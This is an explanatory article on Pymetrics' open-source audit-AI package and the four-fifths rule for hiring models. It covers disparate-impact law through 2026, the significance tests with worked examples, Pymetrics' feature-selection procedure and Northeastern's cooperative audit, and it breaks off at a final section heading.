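# Pymetrics' audit-AI library and its testing of hiring models against the four-fifths rule

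## What audit-AI is and the rule it tests

audit-AI is a free Python package that tests whether a scoring system passes people from different demographic groups at different rates. The user supplies a score for each person and a label for that person's group, such as "female" or "Hispanic". The package then compares how often each group reaches the cutoff, the score at or above which a person counts as passing. Pymetrics, a New York company that sold hiring assessments to large employers, wrote the software for its own use and published it in May 2018.

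Pymetrics scored job applicants on computer games instead of questionnaires, partly because men and women can answer a direct question such as "Do you take risks?" differently. VentureBeat reported at the launch that, for each role, the company invited a client's top performers to play games that measured roughly 90 behavioural, emotional and cognitive traits. It built a model of what set those people apart and used it to score applicants by how similar they were to the top performers. More than 60 companies were customers at the time, including Unilever, Accenture, LinkedIn and Tesla.

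At some of Pymetrics' clients, the top performers came largely from one demographic group. A model trained on such people can pick up traits that are common in the group but have little to do with the work, even if it never receives anyone's race or sex as an input. Lewis Baker, then Pymetrics' lead data scientist, told VentureBeat that a trait might predict "the homogeneity of the people who went through it" and not job performance. The company used audit-AI to find such traits and keep its models from weighting them too heavily.

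Baker's team wrote audit-AI to take the output of almost any model. Pymetrics' documentation lists credit scores, home loans and predictions of reoffending as possible subjects. It also says the package can "measure and mitigate" discriminatory patterns, and calls it a library of "fairness-aware machine learning algorithms". Both descriptions overstate what it does. Researchers normally use "fairness-aware" for methods that change how a model learns, for instance by penalising it during training when its predictions differ between groups. Every feature that Pymetrics lists for audit-AI is a statistical test, an estimate or a plot. None of them retrains a model, reweights data or adjusts a score. VentureBeat correctly reported that the package detects a disparity and that removing it is up to whoever built the model. The trade site InfoQ repeated the company's wording, even in its headline,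 *Pymetrics Open-Sources Fairness-Aware Machine Learning Algorithms*.

### Release and uptake

Pymetrics created the GitHub repository for audit-AI on 17 May 2018 and uploaded the first versions to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the next day. The code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell it. Version 0.0.3, from June 2019, is labelled "alpha", meaning software at an early stage of development. The newest release is 0.1.1, and the last recorded change to the repository was on 29 July 2020. Harver, another maker of hiring software, bought Pymetrics in August 2022.

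Apart from the launch coverage, the package drew modest attention. At the latest available count, on 14 October 2024, its GitHub repository had 312 stars (users' bookmarks) and 46 forks (copies that other programmers make to work on). The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI also has an entry for it, *Audit-AI (Bias Testing for Generalized Machine Learning Applications)*, but the entry contains no use cases, and the OECD neither vets nor endorses the tools it lists. Stars and catalogue entries are poor measures of how many companies use the software. The best-documented use of audit-AI is Pymetrics' own.

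### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts have recognised two forms of discrimination under it. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when an employer turns someone down because she is a woman. Disparate impact requires no proof of intent. It occurs when an employer applies the same rule to everybody, the rule disproportionately harms a protected group, and the needs of the job do not justify it. The Supreme Court interpreted the statute to cover disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power had required a high-school diploma or a pass on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disadvantaged Black applicants and employees. Congress added disparate impact to the text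 of Title VII in 1991.

Such a case has three steps, as Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. The plaintiff first shows, usually with statistics, that a particular practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice by showing it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs. Audit-AI compares pass rates, which is mainly relevant to the first step. A poor result does not establish illegal discrimination, because the employer may have a good defence. Comparing pass rates also doesn't test whether the assessment predicts who will do the job well.

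The four-fifths rule comes from federal agencies, several of which had issued differing guidance on employment tests after 1964. In August 1978 the Civil Service Commission, the Departments of Labor and Justice, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, agreed on a common text. They published it in the Federal Register as the *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The central concept in the Uniform Guidelines is adverse impact, a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group under a procedure that is neutral on its face. Employers had to validate a test only if it had an adverse impact, which meant showing by a formal study that the test related to the job. Validation is technical and expensive, so employers had a strong reason to stay within whatever threshold the agencies set for adverse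 impact.

They drew it with simple arithmetic. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who pass. Dividing that rate by the rate of the most successful group gives the group's impact ratio. Pymetrics works through an example in audit-AI's documentation with 4,000 people, 1,000 from each of four groups:

| Group | Number who pass | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 270 | 27% | 1.000 |
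| White | 260 | 26% | 0.963 |
| Asian | 250 | 25% | 0.926 |
| Hispanic/Latino | 240 | 24% | 0.889 |

The lowest figure in the last column, 0.889, is the minimum bias ratio for race and ethnicity, which Pymetrics calls the "bias ratio". It is above 0.8, so this model passes.

Under the Guidelines, the federal enforcement agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, and will generally not regard a higher one that way. A smaller difference in selection rates can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. The make-up of the applicant pool also matters, because a recruitment drive that brings in many extra applicants from a disadvantaged group can lower that group's selection rate, while an employer that discourages such applicants can make its figures look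 better. The agencies also said the rule was not for resolving individual complaints.

A gap between groups has practical significance if it is large enough to matter, and audit-AI measures its size with the impact ratio. Statistical significance concerns whether the gap could be due to chance, and the usual standard is a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the groups had equal chances of passing.

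The four-fifths rule and tests of statistical significance can disagree. Raghavan and Kim imagine two firms that each hire 30% of their male applicants and 20% of their female applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.67. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten. At the small firm, hiring one more woman and one fewer man would reverse the result, and the rule would then indicate adverse impact against men. Even at the larger firm, the gap is not statistically significant at the 5% level, since a z-test gives a p-value of about 0.10. With 200 applicants of each sex and the same hiring rates, the p-value falls to about 0.02, although the impact ratio is still 0.67. In large samples, a gap can pass the four-fifths rule and still be statistically significant. If 50% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women pass, the impact ratio is 0.96, but chance alone would produce a gap at least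 that wide less than one time in a hundred.

Pymetrics' documentation wrongly calls the 0.8 threshold "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". In 1978 the agencies presented it as a "rule of thumb", a practical device for directing their attention to serious discrepancies. The Supreme Court observed in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) that courts, too, had treated it as no more than a rule of thumb. Federal appeals courts have agreed. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), for example, the First Circuit accepted the rule as a helpful benchmark in certain circumstances but declined to treat it as decisive. Raghavan and Kim conclude that a court can find disparate impact when the ratio is above four-fifths and can decline to find it when the ratio is below. Judges more often rely on tests of statistical significance, several of which audit-AI also includes. The EEOC (2026) describes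 its power to issue legislative regulations under Title VII as limited to procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so it could hardly have made 0.8 a binding standard.

A company that treats the 0.8 threshold as the law may stop checking a model once it passes, even though a plaintiff with a large sample could still establish the first step of a case.

### The law in December 2026

The federal government has turned against the Guidelines. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order directs the EEOC to eliminate disparate-impact claims from its enforcement work, including by dismissing lawsuits, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The commission's enforcement plan for 2025 to 2029 increases scrutiny of race- and sex-conscious practices, including some diversity programmes, according to the law firm AGG in *What Employers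 Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*.

In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the commission applied them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel answered on 9 June that they were not, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office objects that the Guidelines allow liability for unequal outcomes regardless of an employer's likely intent, which presses employers to make decisions by race. It considers aptitude tests presumptively job-related and says an employer needs to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. It also considers the validation rules far too burdensome, counting 34 "essential" requirements for documenting one of the three accepted kinds of study.

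In its opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination when its purpose is to alter the racial balance. This bears directly on Pymetrics' use of audit-AI, since a company that prefers one hiring model to another because of its impact ratios by race could fit that description. The office relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that New Haven violated Title VII by throwing out a promotion exam because white firefighters did better on it. But New Haven acted after candidates had taken the exam, while Pymetrics chose its models before using them on applicants, and a court might well find that difference important.

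Other agencies have moved in the same direction. The Labor Department's office for federal contractors had already proposed deleting its own copy of the Guidelines in July 2025, the law firm Littler reported. After the June 2026 opinion, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the successor to the Civil Service Commission, removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. The change took effect on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC put rescission on its agenda for the coming year, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), and by October it had sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

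As of early December 2026, the EEOC is not known to have finally rescinded the Guidelines, and the Office of Legal Counsel itself described them in June as still in effect. They therefore appear to stand for private employers, though all four agencies behind them, or their successors, have now disowned them or proposed to drop them.

Their withdrawal would not end disparate-impact law. According to AGG's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional*, the June opinion changes neither Title VII nor existing precedents, and private plaintiffs can still sue unless courts rule otherwise. Private suits matter because civil rights groups and private litigants brought most of the cases that shaped this area of law. A plaintiff who sues in 2027 would still need selection-rate statistics, and an employer would still want to know its own figures first.

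New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law requires employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for hiring or promotion to obtain a bias audit every year and post a summary of it, including selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and still comply. Because it is a city law, it does not depend on the federal Guidelines remaining in force. A vendor cannot satisfy it by running audit-AI on its own models because the audit must be done by an independent auditor.

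## Running the tests on a model's scores

### From scores to a minimum bias ratio

An audit-AI run starts with two columns of equal length: a score for each person and a label for that person's group. The function `bias_test_check` applies the tests at one cutoff, and `plot_threshold_tests` plots their results over a range of cutoffs. For a model built with scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library for Python, the code looks like this:

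```python
from auditai.misc import bias_test_check
from auditai.viz import plot_threshold_tests

scores = clf.predict_proba(X)[:, 1]
bias_test_check(labels=df['gender'], results=scores, category='Gender')
plot_threshold_tests(labels=df['gender'], results=scores, category='Gender')
```

Here `clf` is the trained model, `X` holds the data it scores and `df` holds the labels. Scikit-learn returns one column of probabilities for each outcome, in this case failing and passing. The tests need only the second column, which `[:, 1]` selects. The sample code in Pymetrics' documentation leaves out that selection. The user repeats the calls for race and any other category of interest.

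`bias_test_check` prints its result as a sentence. In the documentation's sample, gender passes the four-fifths test, three significance tests "and Bayes Factor at 50.00". The 50.00 is probably the cutoff, which the sample call leaves at the package's default, rather than the Bayes factor itself. An employer that will use a different cutoff should check the plot for the results at that cutoff.

The calculation behind the output is short enough to do by hand. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues reproduce Pymetrics' instructions in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. The analyst keeps only the data for one position at one location and drops any group that makes up less than 2% of it. The analyst calculates the remaining groups' impact ratios and runs the significance tests on each comparison. The lowest impact ratio is the minimum bias ratio. The analyst repeats these steps for the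 next demographic category, position and location.

The 2% rule keeps tiny groups from dominating the result, but a group's share of the pool is a poor guide to whether it is big enough to test. In a pool of 10,000 people, the rule removes a group of 199, even though that is large enough to reveal a big gap. In a pool of 500, it keeps a group of ten, which is too small to reveal much.

### Testing whether chance could explain the gap

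The impact ratio takes no account of how many people there are in each group, so audit-AI adds several tests that do. The pooled z-test compares two groups. If p₁ and p₂ are their selection rates, n₁ and n₂ their sizes and p̄ the selection rate of the two groups combined, then

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The denominator of z is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if both groups had the same underlying rate. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 means a p-value under 0.05. In the documentation's example of four groups of 1,000 people, the largest gap is between Black people, with 270 passing, and Hispanic people, with 240 passing. Dividing that gap of 0.03 by the denominator, 0.0195, gives a z of 1.54 and a p-value of about 0.12. The z-test suits comparisons of two large groups whose selection rates are not too close to 0 or 1.

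With three or more groups, the chi-squared test is a better starting point because it covers them all at once. It compares the observed number of people in each cell of the table (O) with the number expected if every group had the same selection rate (E):

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

In the example, 25.5% of all 4,000 people pass, so the expected result for each group is 255 passes and 745 failures. The four groups' passes differ from 255 by 5, 15, 15 and 5, and their failures differ from 745 by the same amounts. The squares of these four differences add up to 500, so the chi-squared statistic is 500/255 + 500/745, or about 2.63. With four groups there are three degrees of freedom, and the p-value is about 0.45, which means that differences at least this large would occur about 45% of the time if all four groups had the same chance of passing. A significant chi-squared result would show that the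 groups' pass rates differ, but not which group is responsible.

*Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (2026) notes that when there are only two groups, χ² is z squared and the two tests are equivalent. A model that passes both on gender has therefore passed only one test. The printed p-values can still differ because some software applies a continuity correction, which shrinks the gap slightly before calculating χ².

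Both tests rely on approximations that become unreliable when the expected counts are small. Fisher's exact test avoids this by treating the total number of passes, m, as fixed and counting the ways of dividing them between the groups. The probability that exactly a of them fall in the first group is

P(a) = C(n₁, a) × C(n₂, m − a) / C(n₁ + n₂, m)

where C(n, a) is the number of ways to choose a people from n. The p-value is the total probability of all divisions no more likely than the observed one. A common rule is to use Fisher's test when more than 20% of the expected counts are below five, and the Python package equiboots switches to it automatically in that case if there are two groups.

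A p-value above 0.05 can mean that the groups pass at the same rate or that there are too few people to tell. The Bayes factor helps to separate the two. It is the probability of the data if the groups share one selection rate, divided by their probability if each group has its own. Dablander, Huth and colleagues (2021), in *A Puzzle of Proportions*, describe the usual version, which they call the "Independent Beta" approach. It treats every possible selection rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand, which is the "prior". With that prior, the Bayes factor in favour of equal rates works out as Fisher's P(a) multiplied by a term that depends only on the group sizes:

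BF = P(a) × (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (n₁ + n₂ + 1)

By convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence of no difference, one between 3 and 10 is moderate and one above 10 is strong. A factor below 1 favours a difference, and its inverse gives the strength of that evidence on the same scale. This is the general method, and Pymetrics' documentation does not give the prior or the pass mark that audit-AI uses.

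The choice of prior can greatly change the result, especially when selection rates are very low or very high. Dablander and colleagues reanalysed a medical trial in which 15 of 493 women in one group and 13 of 488 in the other lost a pregnancy. The usual prior gave a Bayes factor of 12.30 in favour of equal rates. Another prior, which assumes that the two groups' rates are probably close to each other and rarely extreme, gave 1.17. Dablander and colleagues prefer the second as a default. A hiring model that passes only 3% of applicants would raise the same problem, so a large Bayes factor in favour of equal pass rates would be weaker evidence than it appears.

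### The same ratio with more or fewer people

The table applies the tests to the documentation's extreme pair, to the same rates with ten times as many people, and to the two imaginary firms from Raghavan and Kim.

| Passes in each group | Impact ratio | z | z-test p | Fisher p | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 and 240 of 1,000 | 0.889 | 1.54 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 6.3 for equal rates |
| 2,700 and 2,400 of 10,000 | 0.889 | 4.87 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | about 2,100 for a difference |
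| 30 and 20 of 100 | 0.667 | 1.63 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 1.8 for equal rates |
| 3 and 2 of 10 | 0.667 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 2.0 for equal rates |

Multiplying the number of people by ten leaves the ratio at 0.889 and multiplies z by the square root of ten. The model still passes the four-fifths rule, but chance no longer plausibly explains the gap. Raghavan and Kim point out that with enough data, a test will detect even small, idiosyncratic differences that may not merit legal action.

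Both firms fail the four-fifths rule and pass every significance test. The p-value of 1 at the smaller firm does not prove equal treatment. The firm hired five of 20 applicants, and a split of three and two is as even as possible, so Fisher's test could not have given a lower figure. The Bayes factors for both firms are weak, which more fairly reflects how little the data show.

Even the larger firm has too few applicants to reliably detect a gap of this size. If its true hiring rates were 30% and 20%, a z-test on 100 men and 100 women would reach significance only about 37% of the time. To raise that to 80%, a common target, the firm would need nearly 300 of each. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) recommends doing this calculation before an audit, since a non-significant result means little if the test had a poor chance of finding a real gap.

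A range around the ratio is also useful. Audit-AI's `sim_beta_ratio` appears, from its name, to produce one by simulation. The general technique is to draw a plausible selection rate for each group from a beta distribution based on its passes and failures, divide one rate by the other and repeat thousands of times. For the documentation's extreme pair and a uniform prior, 95% of the simulated ratios would lie between about 0.77 and 1.03. About 8% would be below 0.8, so there is some chance that the true ratio fails the rule even though the observed 0.889 passes. For the smaller of Raghavan and Kim's firms, the range would run from under 0.2 to well over 2. An early version of the function also returned a Bayes factor, which Pymetrics later removed, according to the changelog kept by the software-security company Safety CLI.

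All these calculations assume that each row is a separate person whose result is independent of the others. If someone applies for five jobs with the same game scores, the five rows contain much less information than five applicants would, and the p-values are too low.

### Comparing scores, regions and periods

For models that predict a quantity instead of a pass or fail, Pymetrics also lists analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the groups' average scores and needs no cutoff. Its F statistic is the variation between the group averages divided by the variation among people within the groups, with each adjusted for the number of groups and people. A large F means that chance alone would rarely produce such large differences between the averages.

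Two groups with the same average score can still have different selection rates. Suppose both groups' scores are normally distributed, but one group's standard deviation is 20% larger. At a cutoff that 10% of the narrower group pass, about 14% of the wider group pass. The impact ratio is 0.70, and ANOVA is not designed to detect the difference in spread that causes it. A company that uses scores to make decisions therefore needs to test the decisions too.

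When the data come from several regions or periods, adding them all together can produce a gap that exists in none of them. Imagine an employer that hires in two cities:

| City | Women who pass | Men who pass |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| B | 80 of 400 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Both | 160 of 500 (32%) | 340 of 500 (68%) |

The combined impact ratio is 0.47, although women and men have identical selection rates in each city. More women applied where few people pass. Statisticians call this kind of reversal or distortion Simpson's paradox, and LibreTexts' *Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel Test* recommends the test of that name for avoiding it. In each city, the test compares the number of women who passed (a) with the number expected if sex made no difference (E). It adds up the differences before squaring them, and divides by the sum of the variances (V):

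χ² = [Σ(a − E)]² / ΣV

Here the result is zero, because women pass at exactly the expected rate in both cities. The test is good at finding a modest gap that recurs in every region or year, even if no single table is large enough to show it. Gaps in opposite directions cancel out, and the test can miss them, so an analyst should look at the separate tables too.

The statistics library statsmodels offered the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test 15 months before audit-AI came out, although Pymetrics wrote in the documentation that, to its knowledge, audit-AI was the first open-source Python implementation. Statsmodels added tools for contingency tables in version 0.8.0, released in February 2017. *Release 0.8.0* lists them as new, and the documentation for the `StratifiedTable` class names the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel procedure. Version 0.0.3 of audit-AI lists statsmodels as a required package, according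 to Pymetrics' release data. The statsmodels test works only on tables with two groups and two outcomes, as the blog post *Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test* (2024) points out, but Pymetrics did not limit its claim to larger tables.

### Moving the cutoff

A model has a separate impact ratio for each cutoff, so a small difference in scores between groups can pass the four-fifths rule at one cutoff and fail it at another. Suppose two groups of 1,000 have normally distributed scores with the same spread and averages 0.2 standard deviations apart. With a difference this small, the two distributions overlap almost entirely.

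| Higher group's selection rate | Lower group's selection rate | Impact ratio | Gap in percentage points | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.1% | 0.84 | 7.9 | 3.56 |
| 30% | 23.4% | 0.78 | 6.6 | 3.31 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 | 3.1 | 2.47 |

As the cutoff rises, the impact ratio falls because the lower-scoring group's pass rate drops proportionally faster. The statistical evidence of a gap also weakens, because fewer people pass and the gap in percentage points shrinks. With 500 people in each group, z at the strictest cutoff would be about 1.75, so the model would fail the four-fifths rule but pass the significance test. At the most lenient cutoff, it would pass the four-fifths rule but fail the significance test.

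Raghavan and Kim use two hiring processes to question whether the ratio sensibly ranks gaps in hiring rates. One hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.75. The other hires 90% and 73%, for a ratio of 0.81. Only the first fails the four-fifths rule, but for every 1,000 Black applicants it hires five fewer than it would at the white rate, while the second hires 170 fewer. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the z-scores would be about 0.85 and 9.8. They argue that it is far from obvious that the first process is the greater threat to equal opportunity.

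`plot_threshold_tests` is useful for this reason. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, reports that Pymetrics itself tested its final models at two cutoffs. At the far ends of the plot, nearly everyone passes or nearly everyone fails, so the results mean little. An early version of audit-AI could not calculate Bayes factors when everyone fell on the same side of the cutoff, a bug that Pymetrics later fixed.

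The plot could also help an employer find a cutoff at which a model passes even though its selection rates are uneven at other cutoffs. Some employers use no fixed cutoff. They interview applicants in order of score until they fill the job, or give recruiters the scores to weigh alongside other information. Raghavan and Kim warn that in those cases, selection rates at an assumed cutoff may not reflect how the model affects people.

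### Reading a mixed result

If the ratio is below 0.8 but the p-value is above 0.05, the sample is usually small. The gap may be real, and the right response is to collect more data. Wang (2026), in *A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning*, gives an example in which a system selects 12 of 40 people from one group and 80 of 200 from another, for an impact ratio of 0.75. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in selection rates runs from 26 percentage points against the first group to 6 points in its favour, so the data are compatible with both a severe gap and none. Wang suggests considering precautions then if the potential harm is serious.

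If the ratio is above 0.8 but the p-value is below 0.05, the sample is usually large and the gap is probably real. Whether the gap is big enough to matter is a matter of judgement, which a significance test can't settle. Converting the gap into a number of people helps. If the pass rates are 27% and 24%, a company that screens 100,000 people from the group with the lower rate would pass 3,000 fewer of them than it would at the higher rate.

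Running many tests makes false alarms likely. Wang notes that about five of 100 independent tests at the 5% level will be significant even if there is no disparity. An auditor who makes five comparisons at each of two cutoffs has run ten tests. If they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. Tests at neighbouring cutoffs are far from independent because mostly the same people pass at both, so 20 points along a plot provide less evidence than 20 independent tests would.

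Picking the highest and lowest groups creates the same problem. The p-value of 0.12 for the documentation's extreme pair would be right if the analyst had chosen those two groups in advance. Adjusting for their selection as the furthest apart of four groups raises it to about 0.41, close to the chi-squared result. The minimum bias ratio does not include this adjustment. With five groups of 100 people each, it will fall below 0.8 close to half the time even if everyone has a 50% chance of passing.

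The Bonferroni method, one of the standard corrections for the p-values, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so ten tests would each need a p-value below 0.005. Holm's method is a somewhat less strict version. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. All three make real gaps harder to detect, which favours the employer in a bias audit. Wang advises choosing a few main comparisons before seeing any results and treating everything else as a lead that needs further evidence. For a hiring model, the main comparisons should include every large enough group at the cutoff the employer will actually use.

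## Choosing a model that passes before it is used

Pymetrics built many models for each job and tested them for adverse impact before using any on applicants. When a model failed, the company tried a different set of features, which were measurements of how people played its games. If no model passed, it deployed none. The most complete public account of the procedure comes from Wilson and colleagues, who examined the company's code in the summer of 2020.

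### Three groups of players

A Pymetrics job analyst first asked the client what the job involved and how the client judged performance. Employees already in the job played twelve games derived from psychological studies, and the client supplied data on their job performance. The high performers, typically 50 to 100 people, formed the "in group".

Pymetrics then compared the top performers with an "out group" drawn from its database of more than two million past players and meant to approximate the likely applicants. The basic design outlasted the company's sale to Harver. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) still describes a comparison between top performers and a baseline sample.

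The bias group was a separate set of past players who had volunteered their gender and their race or ethnicity after the games. It typically had over 10,000 members, and Pymetrics aimed for equal numbers from each demographic group. This balance gave small minorities enough members for a fairly stable impact ratio. A client's own top performers could not have served as the bias group, because a minority that makes up 4% of 75 people has only three members, and an employer may not want to disclose its staff's demographics.

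Before training, Pymetrics removed players who had missed more than two games, filled remaining gaps with the median value for the feature and put all the features on a common scale. It then trained a support vector machine (SVM), an algorithm that finds the boundary separating two sets of examples by the widest possible margin. The code used 64 features. In their report to Pymetrics, Wilson and colleagues call the algorithm a "biased SVM". The term usually refers to a version that penalises mistakes on known examples more heavily than mistakes on unlabelled ones, not to demographic bias. The unequal penalties suit this problem because some people in the out group might have been excellent at the job.

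### What "removing biased features" means

Sixty-four features can form about 18 billion billion sets, far too many to try. Pymetrics used a beam search, which keeps only the most promising sets at each step and builds on those, to look for the most predictive and least biased set. It measured bias by the impact ratio at the 70th percentile of scores. A data scientist could also check how each feature correlated with demographics and drop the obviously biased ones by hand.

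The percentiles came from how Pymetrics reported results to clients. It usually labelled applicants at or above the 70th percentile "Highly Recommended", those between the 50th and 70th "Recommended" and the rest "Not Recommended". A model's impact ratio depends on the cutoff, so the final model had to reach 0.8 at both percentiles. It also had to meet minimum standards for predictive performance. Pymetrics deployed the best performer among the models that passed and used the size of the remaining gap only to break ties.

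The figures in this table are invented. Each ratio is the lower of the minimum bias ratios for gender and for race.

| Candidate | Features kept | Accuracy | Ratio at 50th percentile | Ratio at 70th percentile | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 76% | 0.81 | 0.71 | Fails |
| B | 57 | 74% | 0.78 | 0.82 | Fails |
| C | 52 | 72% | 0.87 | 0.82 | Passes |
| D | 47 | 72% | 0.91 | 0.88 | Passes; deployed |
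| E | 31 | 67% | 0.97 | 0.95 | Passes |

Candidate A is the most accurate but fails at the higher cutoff. B passes at the 70th percentile but fails at the 50th, so a search that looked only at the 70th would keep it until the final check. C and D are equally accurate, so the data scientist picks D for its smaller gap between groups. E treats the groups most equally but isn't chosen, because how far a model exceeds 0.8 matters only in a tie. D is four percentage points less accurate than A. "Accuracy" here means how well a model tells a client's high performers from other players, not how well it predicts a new employee's work.

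No applicant's race or sex enters any of these models. Demographics have their effect earlier, by determining which features the model may use. Suppose a model adds up its features, each multiplied by a weight w, and d is the difference between men's and women's averages on a feature. The gap in average scores is then

gap = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

If men average 0.4 higher on one feature with a weight of 0.5, that feature adds 0.20 to the gap in average scores. If women average 0.3 higher on another feature with the same weight, that feature subtracts 0.15, leaving a gap of 0.05 in men's favour. Removing only the first feature would leave a gap of 0.15 in women's favour. Whether removing a feature narrows the gap therefore depends on the other features, which is a good reason to search over whole sets. Retraining also changes the weights, and a correlated feature can take over the role of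 the one that Pymetrics removed.

Pymetrics used the bias group to guide the search, though not to train the models, and then used it again for the final check. This makes the chosen model look somewhat fairer than it is. Suppose a model has a true impact ratio of 0.78, and 30% of people in the group with the higher pass rate pass. In samples with 2,000 people in each group, it would score 0.8 or better by chance about a third of the time. A search that tries many models and keeps those that reach 0.8 will therefore tend to keep some that passed by chance. Using a new bias group for the final check would have corrected for this.

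Pymetrics kept the code for training and searching private. An outsider can use audit-AI to calculate the ratios in the table, but has to write the loop that drops features, retrains the model and tests it again. The auditors' public report gives only a simplified description of the training process, because they redacted the detailed version at Pymetrics' request.

### The Northeastern audit

In March 2020, Pymetrics contracted Northeastern University to audit this process. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist there, led a team of four, which delivered a report to the company. In March 2021, the team and four Pymetrics employees published a paper together at a leading conference on algorithmic fairness. Wilson and colleagues call their approach a "cooperative audit" because outsiders did the testing and the company gave them access to its code and data.

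The auditors asked five questions:

- Did the code calculate the minimum bias ratio correctly, for both genders and all five racial and ethnic groups?
- Did the models use demographic data as an input?
- Could someone get a biased model past the tests by manipulating the training data?
- Were there safeguards against mistakes or misconduct by Pymetrics' own staff?
- Did the way Pymetrics prepared its data undermine the tests?

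Pymetrics supplied eight notebooks, documents that combine code with its results. One was the blank template that Pymetrics' data scientists filled in for each new client. Six came from recent projects. Pymetrics chose five of those at random and added the sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the adverse-impact testing. The eighth came with the full data for its project, and the auditors spent most of their time on it.

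The auditors found no errors in the calculation of the ratio. The training data contained no demographic information and no obvious stand-ins for it, such as postcodes. These findings concern Pymetrics' private code. They do not report testing the public package, so their work is no evidence that audit-AI's other features, such as its Bayes factor, are correct.

For the third question, the auditors imagined a client that wanted Pymetrics' approval for a biased model. Such a client might submit only white men as its top performers, or have one employee play the games 50 times and pass the results off as 50 people. The auditors made up groups of top performers that varied in size and composition, including some with too many white men. Sometimes the search found no model that met the four-fifths rule, and the process stopped. In other cases it found a compliant model despite the skewed data.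 No biased model got through without the code flagging it.

That result depended on data scientists following the procedure. Nothing in the notebook prevented them from uploading a model without running the tests, and the production system did not repeat the tests. Instead, Pymetrics required the data scientist to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, copy in the accuracy and pass rates, and explain any significant departure from the template. A second data scientist then reviewed the notebook and the checklist. Wilson and colleagues considered this reasonable protection against negligence and malice, and thought it would be extremely difficult to build restrictions into the notebook. But recalculating the ratio at upload would need only scores, group labels and a cutoff, and it would have caught a failing model that both data scientists missed.

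### Filling in missing values

The auditors did their most detailed statistical work on missing data. Of the 10,786 people in the bias-group data they received, about a quarter lacked at least one feature, often because they had skipped all or part of a game. Black players tended to have more missing values than others. Pymetrics filled every gap with the median for all players, although many features had different distributions in different groups. A biased model might have passed because the filled-in values made the groups look more alike than they were.

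The auditors tested seven methods of filling in missing data. They took the 8,120 players with complete data, deleted between 10% and 50% of the values, filled them in again with each method and compared the results with the real values. Using the median was the least accurate method, and the most accurate was a decision tree, which predicts a missing value from the person's other values.

The better methods made little difference to whether the model Pymetrics had chosen for this client passed. The model kept 44 of the 64 features and was 72% accurate. When the auditors filled in the bias groups' missing data by the other methods and retested the model, it still met the four-fifths rule at cutoffs up to 80, well above the 70 that Pymetrics used for its top tier. They concluded that using medians did not undermine the tests, but they had the data to check this for only one client.

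The two publications differ on whether a better model was available. In their report, Wilson and colleagues describe training new models on data filled in by each method. The one based on decision trees had a significantly higher minimum bias ratio at a cutoff of 80, and they call it the fairest overall, but it identified only 68% of high performers, against 75% for the original. Another model identified 77% and had ratios similar to the original's. The conference paper omits these results and says that the team could not find a model that outperformed the original in fairness or predictive performance. That claim is defensible if it means that no model was clearly better overall, but someone who read only the paper would not learn that the team had trained a fairer one.

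### What the audit left out

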